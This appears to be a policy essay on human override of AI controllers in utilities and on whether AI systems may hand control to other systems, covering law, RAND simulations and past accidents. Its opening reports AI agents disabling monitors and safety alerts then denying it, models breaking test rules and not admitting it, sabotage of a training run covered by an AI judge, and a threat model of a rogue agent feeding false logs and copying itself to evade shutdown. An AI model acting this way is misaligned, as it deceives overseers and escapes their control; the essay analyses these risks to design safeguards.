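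In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from its everyday work. One agent suppressed safety alerts meant for staff, and another removed a safety monitor and then wrongly denied doing so, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The second agent had been told never to disable the monitor but passed on a looser version of that instruction when it gave the job to another agent, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's systems didn't automatically stop either agent. The company said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

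The UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes broke the rules by going beyond what the task allowed (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models admitted it less than half the time. More capable models didn't break the rules more often, so the institute suspects that training affects this behaviour more than ability does. The institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

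A second AI model won't necessarily catch sabotage by the first. DeBardeleben describes simulations by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and didn't report the sabotage, because it shared the agent's objection.

None of these agents was running a power grid or a waterworks, and we can't tell from the disclosures how common such behaviour is. OpenAI has warned that its reports describe individual cases and aren't evidence of how often they happen, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

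This evidence is enough for a utility to rule out any override that depends on the agent's cooperation. To confirm that the pump has started, the operator should read a flow meter rather than ask the agent. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the override, its alarms or the software that records grants. Microsoft applies the same principle by giving its agents no direct write access to network devices.

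### Why cutting the electricity is a weak last resort

If an AI system ignores every other control, a natural idea is to unplug the data centre it runs on. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues at Brown University examined whether the US authorities could do this. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that cutting power from the grid is "at best a weak backstop". They place it at the end of a ladder of responses, each of which can fail:

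| Response | Who would carry it out | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The AI developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system or cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers that the developer doesn't control |
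| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force other companies to cut its network links | Internet carriers and data-centre landlords | Many companies must act, one missed link is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Cut power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

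The paper considers a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. In its example, a company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent in a rented part of a data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and feeds the company false logs. The original developer can't shut the agent down because it has no control over the agent or its hardware.

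The authorities would then probably have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that US electricity law has no provision for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. By the time a court issued an order, the agent might have copied itself elsewhere. Even a prompt order might not work, because data centres that were cut off from the grid in two recent events kept running on their own generators and batteries. Finding the right building can also be difficult. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so there are more possible sites, and they are smaller.

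Colgan and colleagues note that several of these responses could fail together for the same reason. A capable system might deceive or pressure the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers that would carry it out. Backup controllers can also be defeated by a shared cause, but here the AI system itself may be that cause.

The analysis covers only US law and leaves out controls built into the model. Some agents might move to new computers faster than anyone could detect them, and according to the paper, a power cut is unlikely to work at all against them. The paper gives no estimate of how likely any of these situations is.

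A waterworks has a better option than the authorities in this example because it owns the pumps. If its PLCs can reject all outside commands, it can stop the AI system from controlling the pumps without knowing where the system is running. Cutting power to the data centre could make matters worse if the utility has no fallback, because the pumps would lose their controller.

### The argument for keeping override in human hands

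The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, as reported in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The case for giving people this power in infrastructure rests on four premises:

1. Automation meets cases that it wasn't built for.
2. People can sometimes recognise these cases.
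3. Someone must answer for the outcome.
4. While a system's reliability is unproven, an arrangement that people can reverse is safer.

Few people dispute that automated systems can fail in unfamiliar cases. The UK's air traffic software had a long record of success before one flight plan stopped it. A learned model may cope with more surprises than a program with fixed rules, but its limits are harder to find because no engineer wrote them down.

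People do sometimes recognise such cases. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had a similar fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the motor and landed safely. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would hardly have involved so few. But famous successes don't show how often people get it right, and an override can also replace a good decision with a bad one. Override reduces harm overall only if

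errors caught × harm of an error > correct decisions wrongly overridden × harm of a wrong override.

Suppose an AI controller makes one harmful error in every 1,000 decisions, the operator catches half of them, and a wrong override does as much harm as an error. Override helps only if the operator wrongly overrides fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions. If the controller improves to one error in 100,000, the limit becomes one in 200,000, which few people could meet. But if a wrong override does only a hundredth as much harm as an error, the limit for the original controller rises to about one in 20. Filling a reservoir early is a low-harm mistake of this kind, so override is easy to justify there.

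The claim about answering for the outcome is true, but it supports less than it seems to. A company can answer for a lift that no passenger can override, because engineers know how lifts fail and can prevent most failures in advance. If nobody can list the ways an AI system might fail, a company that wants to answer for the result needs a way to step in while the system is running. DeBardeleben considers instead building AI systems that care about penalties, but warns that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects to protect itself.

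The premise about reversibility rests on an override being easier to remove than to restore. A utility that keeps an override can easily remove it later if it proves unnecessary. If the utility removes it and then needs it, the wiring may be gone and the staff may have forgotten how to run the pumps.

Reliability in emergencies also takes a long time to prove. If a controller gets through n storms without failing, the highest failure rate r that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

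(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

After ten storms without a failure, r is still 26 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes about 300 storms, or 30 years at ten storms a year. This assumes that the storms are similar and independent and that the controller stays the same. But a utility would probably update its AI model many times in 30 years. Simulated storms can shorten the wait, but only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

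Together, the premises make a good case for human override of AI systems that work over minutes or hours and have a short track record. The case is weaker for processes that can do harm in seconds and for simple automation with decades of reliable service.

### Objections and replies

#### People are too slow

Protective relays act too quickly for any operator to override them in time, and drivers in simulators sometimes needed half a minute to take control of a car. Human override can't prevent harm that occurs within the first few seconds, but a person can still decide what happens after that.

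Many AI failures also last much longer than a single decision. The agents that compromised Hugging Face acted about once every 12 seconds for roughly two and a half days. Nobody could have approved each action, but someone who knew about them on the first day could have stopped the rest.

Software can also stop an agent and let a person review the case afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that does this when it finds a possible problem, though the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. In infrastructure, such a monitor should also switch the equipment to its fallback controller.

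#### People also make mistakes

Some of the worst accidents happened because people overrode safety systems that were working. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically when the reactor lost cooling water through a stuck valve. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think there was too much water, so they cut the flow, and about half the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, staff had disabled several protection systems for a test, although a later international review put more of the blame on the reactor's design.

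In 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The automatic warning system told one crew to climb, but a human controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the other crew descended as the warning system had instructed. The collision killed 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the warning system even if a controller disagrees.

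These cases support limiting human override more than abolishing it. For example, an operator might be allowed to overrule the AI system's pumping schedule alone but need a second person's agreement to disable a pump's protective relay, which could switch itself back on after an hour. At Three Mile Island, the operators also lacked the accurate information that a sound override requires.

Deciding which protective functions should outrank people is difficult. MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was meant to keep the aircraft safe, but pilots needed to turn it off. It relied on a single sensor, which is a good reason to give such a program less authority. A protective function should outrank the operator only if it uses independent measurements and has a long record of working correctly, and an AI system new to a plant has no such record.

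#### Attackers can use the override

An override is a powerful command, so it attracts attackers. They might steal an operator's password, or an AI system might persuade the operator to act against the utility's interests. The best protection is to restrict what the override can do. If it can only switch a pumping station to the PLC's simple rule, an attacker who uses it can only make the station cost a little more to run. Key switches at the 41 stations add protection because an attacker would need someone at each station to turn them.

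Removing the override wouldn't keep attackers out. In Ukraine they got in through the ordinary control system, and the staff restored the power using manual control.

#### The operator may take the blame without having real control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, but the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than their confusing control room.

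In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when its own software was driving. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone and could have braked. But Uber had asked her to watch a system that nearly always worked and react within seconds when it didn't, which people do badly.

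Elish's objection is strong against an override that exists only on paper. A utility can address it by making blame depend on whether the operator had what an override needs: information, the right to intervene, time, a channel and a workable state. If any of these was missing, the utility should be held responsible for the failure. Unannounced drills would reveal such gaps before an accident. For example, a supervisor could feed the AI system a false depth reading at one station, with the float switch ready as protection, and measure how long the operator takes to notice and start the pump.

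## Whether an AI system should be allowed to hand over control

Human override lets a person take control from an AI system. Whether the system may hand over control on its own initiative is a separate question. A utility can treat this as two permissions, one to decide when to hand over control and one to decide who receives it. The arguments for allowing it are mostly about timing, and the arguments against it are mostly about the recipient.

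### The case for permission

The case for allowing handover has three premises: some disturbances develop faster than people can respond, another controller may be better able to handle them, and an overloaded system that can't give up control fails along with the equipment it controls. If all three are true, a utility that forbids handover accepts failures it could have avoided.

There is strong evidence that people are sometimes too slow to approve a handover. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first group of generators disconnected. RAND, a US research organisation, describes AI as helping to create a grid that works by the second, much faster than operators can respond. If control has to change hands within those seconds, nobody has time to approve the change first. This shows that some handovers must be automatic, but not that an AI system must start them, because a relay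 or a timer could do so just as well.

A specialised or local controller may also do better than a general one. The controller at a substation measures the voltage directly and keeps working when its link to the regional centre fails. Local control isn't always better, though. In Spain, relays that each protected a single generator together helped to bring down the grid.

An overloaded AI controller needs to hand over control only when its essential work alone exceeds its capacity. Suppose the controller for a regional grid can make 100 decisions a minute and a storm sends it 150 requests a minute. After one minute, a new request waits 30 seconds, which is too long for regulating frequency. After ten minutes, a new request waits five minutes, so the controller is still running but can no longer control the grid usefully. Dropping non-essential requests, known as load shedding, may be enough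 to prevent this.

The case for permission also assumes that the system can tell when to give up control. It can easily recognise overload from the length of the queue, but it is much less likely to notice its own misjudgement. Permission to hand over control therefore helps more with overload and planned maintenance than with the system's own errors.

### Whether failover fixed in advance would be enough

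Engineers can meet much of this need without leaving any decision to the AI system. A separate timer can measure how long the controller takes to respond and switch to a standby when the delay passes ten seconds. This works even if the AI system doesn't detect that it is overloaded, and staff can test it before a storm.

The utility can plan for almost every combination of available standby controllers with a single ranked list, despite the objection that nobody can plan for every situation. Ten controllers, each either available or unavailable, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the timer always picks the highest-ranked available controller, the list covers every combination except the one in which all ten are unavailable.

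A list works less well when the best recipient depends on the kind of trouble. If a storm splits the regional grid in two at a place nobody predicted, the first controller on the list may be in the wrong part. Engineers can add a rule that the recipient must be in the same part as the equipment, but they won't think of every rule like this.

The AI system may also have warning of a failure that the timer can't detect in advance. For example, it might read in a maintenance note that its data centre will lose power in 20 minutes. It could then start a planned handover while it can still report which lines are damaged and which commands are waiting. If it waited for a failover, it would be too late to make that report.

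This is a good reason to let an AI system decide when to hand over control, but it does not justify letting the system pick an untested recipient.

### The case against permission

#### Nobody may be clearly answerable

Unlike delegation, a handover ends the first controller's role, so if something goes wrong, each company involved can plausibly blame another. Suppose a utility's AI controller hands control of a group of substations to a vendor's agent, which hands control of half of them to another company's agent, and a transformer then catches fire. Investigators have to find out which company controlled the transformer, whether that company had agreed to take control, and whether the fault began before it did.

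Good records solve part of this problem. CISA and its partner agencies recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. Such a log would show which system sent each command, but not which company should pay for the damage. Contracts can settle who pays, provided the utility knows the possible recipients beforehand. The objection is therefore strong against long chains of handovers and unnamed recipients, but weaker against a single handover to a known recipient.

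#### The recipient may be unfit or compromised

The recipient of control may lack spare capacity, a working link to the circuit breakers, or experience running a grid. RAND warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data doesn't represent well. An overloaded controller is also most likely to need help during a disaster, so the recipient may be least reliable when it takes over.

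Attackers could also exploit a handover. The containment rule stops a controller from passing on more authority than it has, but the controller can still pass all of that authority to the wrong recipient. For example, an attacker could flood the controller with false requests until it looks for help, then offer it an agent with plenty of spare capacity. Restricting the controller to a list of recipients would make this attack harder, because the attacker would have to break into a system on the list instead of just making an attractive offer.

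The AI system that hands over control may be the problem. OpenAI has found agents that started new work with monitoring turned off. If an agent could choose any recipient, it might likewise hand control of a substation to a system that nobody was monitoring.

#### Controllers can cause trouble together

Suppose three controllers can each make 100 decisions a minute and a storm sends them 330 requests a minute in total. Their combined backlog grows by 30 requests a minute however they share the work. If each controller hands its excess to the next, control of the same substations keeps passing around the three.

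The handovers also take work. If each uses as much capacity as five decisions, six handovers a minute use up the capacity for another 30, and the backlog grows by 60 decisions a minute instead of 30, even though all three controllers are following a sensible rule. CISA similarly warns that AI may raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. A utility could limit handovers by requiring each substation to stay with its new controller for at least 30 minutes, but the backlog would keep growing unless some of the work was dropped.

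### RAND's simulations of a power grid

In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated how a grid performs as more of its operators use AI. They adapted a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Some operators in the model generate power and try to keep their costs down. Others, called load aggregators, decide how much customer demand to serve and earn money from it. Everyone loses heavily when supply and demand don't match. The grid's overall score is

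score = benefits of consumption − costs of generation − penalty for mismatch.

At each step, the simulation cuts some operators off from communication at random and picks one operator to reconsider its decision. If that operator is cut off, it carries on as before. Otherwise it chooses an action a with probability

exp(T × u(a)) / (sum of exp(T × u) over all its options),

where u is the operator's own payoff and T determines how strongly it favours the best option. This rule leaves some chance of a bad choice. For example, if T × u is 0 for a good option and −5 for a bad one, the operator picks the bad one about 0.7 percent of the time, or roughly seven times in 1,000 choices.

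The researchers represented AI by four advantages and tested them one at a time:

- a wider range of options
- more frequent decisions
- half the risk of losing communication
- a stronger tendency to pick the best option.

In the main tests, an advantage was given to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each kind, or to six operators of only one kind. Each setting was simulated 50 times, with 1,000 steps per simulation.

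Only the wider range of options caused trouble. Operators with this advantage could consider every possible action, while the others could consider only actions close to their current one. The best possible score was about zero.

| Operators who could consider every action | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Score settled at about −970,000 |
| One of each kind | Average final score of about −15,000, reached slowly |
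| Three of each kind | Average final score of about −16,000 |
| Larger numbers of each kind | More and more runs fell towards a poor but stable state, at about −4.5 million |

A few operators with AI therefore improved the grid's performance, but too many made it unstable. Tapia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the mistakes. An operator limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next operator can correct, but one that can consider changes of any size will occasionally make a very large mistake. If it cut 500 megawatts and each of the others could add only 10 at a time, the grid would need 50 corrections, and other operators might make mistakes in the meantime.

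RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves. In the working paper, the limits on those operators mostly helped by keeping mistakes small and slowing the swings.

The simulations are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. The unstable runs represent "AI" only as permission to make large changes and contain no learned model. Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the published results of the model they adapted. In their version, some runs fell into the poor state even under the original rules, which let every operator consider every action. They don't state how many operators the model contains, so readers can't convert the point at which the trouble starts into a share of a real grid. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and its operators never hand over control. The researchers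 call their findings suggestive.

The simulations do support limiting how much a single automated decision may change. Handing over a whole region at once is a very large change, whereas handing over five substations at a time gives others a chance to correct a mistake. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or keeping AI in positions where its errors can't have a disproportionate effect. Such a limit may have a drawback, because the simulated grid scored much worse when nobody could make large changes than when a few operators could.

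### Five rules in the same storm

Suppose again that the AI grid controller can make 100 decisions a minute and a storm sends it 150 requests a minute, and that all of the requests are essential. Help could come from three places:

- Two neighbouring control centres can each make 100 decisions a minute and currently receive 60 requests.
- Simple controllers at the substations can regulate the local voltage by themselves, which would spare the AI system 80 requests a minute.
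- A cloud company offers an AI agent with ample capacity that the utility has never tested.

| Rule | What happens in the storm | What has to be true for the rule to be best |
|---|---|---|
| No handover | The backlog grows by 50 requests a minute | Delay does less harm than any transfer, or staff can step in fast enough |
| Handover only to recipients approved in advance | Each neighbour takes 30 requests a minute, and all three controllers need six seconds on average | The neighbours have spare capacity, and the AI system can choose sensibly between them |
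| Handover only to a simpler fallback | The substations regulate their own voltage, and the AI system needs two seconds on average | Simple controllers can keep the equipment safe without coordination |
| Freedom to give up control but not to choose who receives it | Separate software assigns the excess work according to the utility's plan | The AI system knows when it can't cope, but its choice of recipient isn't trustworthy |
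| Free choice | The cloud agent takes the excess work | The AI system chooses better during the storm than engineers could beforehand |

#### No handover

According to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), an early version of the California bill declared an intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. Such a prohibition would be stricter than a ban on handover, because an AI system would have no control to hand over.

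A ban on handover alone is reasonable for a reservoir that takes 15 hours to run dry. In the storm, the same ban leaves staff to deal with the excess requests. At 50 requests a minute, that would take 250 people if each could deal with two requests in ten minutes, which is about the most an operator can manage with plant alarms.

#### Recipients approved in advance

A utility that approves recipients of control in advance can test their links, agree on liability and check that they don't share its own system's weaknesses. Microsoft's network agents are similarly restricted and can pass changes only to reviewed playbooks. Tomašev and colleagues also favour human approval of handovers, where appropriate.

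This rule can fail when a storm also hits the neighbours. If each already receives 90 requests a minute, neither can take another 30. The approved list therefore needs at least one recipient that the same storm is unlikely to overload.

#### A simpler fallback

The substation controllers are such recipients, because each handles only its own equipment. Sha's Simplex architecture rests on the same idea, and CISA recommends returning to non-AI systems when an AI system performs badly. But the grid loses some coordination, because a substation controller can hold its own voltage steady but can't reroute power around a damaged line 50 kilometres away. This rule is therefore safest for work that engineers can divide into local tasks.

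#### Giving up control without choosing

The UK's flight-planning software, which was ordinary automation, could disconnect itself but not choose its backup. That backup failed, which shows that such a rule works only if the backup plan is sound.

The assignment also has to be automatic. If a person takes five minutes to assign the work, another 250 requests arrive. An AI system might also withdraw too readily and leave others with the difficult cases. A utility can discourage this by recording every withdrawal and having staff review those that happened when the queue was short.

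This rule still lets a system withdraw before it fails, which is the main benefit of allowing handovers, but prevents it from sending control to an attacker or an unmonitored agent. A utility could combine it with two of the other rules by making the substation controllers the default recipients and the neighbours the reserve. In the example, the neighbours would then be needed only if the AI controller failed completely. Each would take half of the remaining 70 requests a minute and need 12 seconds on average.

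#### Free choice

The cloud agent could in theory solve the problem at once, but it has never run this grid and may have the same faults as the AI system it is helping. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to supporting free choice, since they propose that agents bid for tasks, but even they rule out automatic reassignment when an irreversible and critical task fails.

### What the rules say now

#### Guidance from nine agencies

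In voluntary guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its eight partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They also consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions in operational technology.

The guidance advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when an AI system's performance drops too far. Operators should also be able to return to traditional automation or manual control, and should plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. The replacement could in principle be another AI system, but the guidance has no advice on handing control from one AI system to another.

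Keeping a human in the loop is difficult at 150 decisions a minute. The guidance partly addresses this for AI that updates control logic by suggesting that safety thresholds or readings from other sensors be used to create points where a person can step in. An operator could then let routine commands through and review only exceptional ones, such as a command to disconnect a whole district.

#### The EU's AI Act

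The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

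These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems. A system already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private utility that installs an AI controller in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties.

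It is also unclear which controllers count as safety components. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as efficiency or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity seems exempt, but it may still count if a mistake could leave a town without water.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) appeared in May, two months before the amendment. They would limit the infrastructure category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. AI that looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown would be high-risk. AI that warns a control centre of a likely outage would not be, because it is one of several precautions and staff decide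 what to do. A utility could struggle to tell which of these similar examples describes its own system. The guidelines alone won't settle which category applies, because they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) point out.

The draft would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A utility with a good backup might then avoid the high-risk category and its duty of human oversight. This encourages utilities to keep backups, but it could also reward them for running a second copy of the same AI model, which may look like a backup and still share the first copy's errors.

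The Act has no specific rule for one AI system handing control to another. Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid hands its substations over to a second AI system. The person overseeing the first system can still press its stop button, but the second system now runs the substations. The closest provision is Article 25, which requires a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of AI systems that it uses or integrates into its own. A utility's vendor could meet this requirement for systems chosen in advance, but could hardly do so for one that an AI system finds during a storm.

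#### Montana and California

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was much stronger as introduced than as passed. The original bill covered any critical infrastructure that AI controlled in whole or in part. Deployers, the organisations using the AI, would have needed a way to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a fallback that could keep the facility running without AI, and to consider what a shutdown might disrupt.

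The final version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), contains none of these duties. It requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, and the deployer can write it after the system is in use. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. The governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The tracker's heading still describes the bill as requiring shutdowns, but the enacted text doesn't require them.

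California's SB 833 would have gone further, but it did not become law. As of July 2025, the bill would have required a person to monitor the AI system in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, defended this in *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI Used in Critical Infrastructure* as a common-sense way to keep a human in the loop. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), but on 13 August 2026 it was still held in committee in the Assembly.

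The bill had two large gaps. It applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered private electricity companies. It also let an agency replace prior approval with periodic reviews if its own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". Approving 150 decisions a minute would be disruptive, so this exception would probably have applied in the storm. Without the exception, a handover to another AI system would have needed approval like any other action.

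#### Power, aviation and nuclear rules

Older rules for control centres with human staff cover handovers between centres in more detail. The North American reliability standard EOP-008 requires major grid operators to have a backup for their main control centre that can take over fully within two hours, and to test their backup plan every year. This supports choosing and testing recipients in advance, but two hours is far too long to wait when the controller regulates grid frequency, so an automatic system has to do that job until the backup is ready.

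International air traffic rules allow only one control unit to control a flight at any time. A unit can't transfer the flight to another unit without that unit's consent. Both rules would work equally well for AI systems.

Other transport rules deal with machines that hand control to people. US aircraft certification rules require a quick way for each pilot to disconnect the autopilot. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping in cars, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as stopping.

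Separate treaties and EU laws govern nuclear power, so the European Commission's draft excludes safety components in nuclear energy production from the AI Act's infrastructure category. The category could still cover the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant. US rules have long reserved a reactor's controls for licensed operators, which leaves little room for an AI system to operate them, let alone hand over control.

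#### Handover from one AI system to another

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Control passing from AI to people or simpler systems | Control passing from AI to another AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | Advises a way back to ordinary automation or manual control | No specific advice |
| EU AI Act | Duties for infrastructure start on 2 December 2027 | Requires that people can override and stop the system | No specific rule |
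| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | No requirement | No requirement |
| California's SB 833 | Not enacted | Would have required human approval of actions, with an exception | Would have treated it like any other action |

None of the four measures specifies which AI systems may receive control, how they must accept it, or who is accountable afterwards. A utility that allows such handovers has to settle these questions in its own procedures and contracts. The air traffic rules are a good starting point because a utility can apply them without first deciding how intelligent or trustworthy either controller is.
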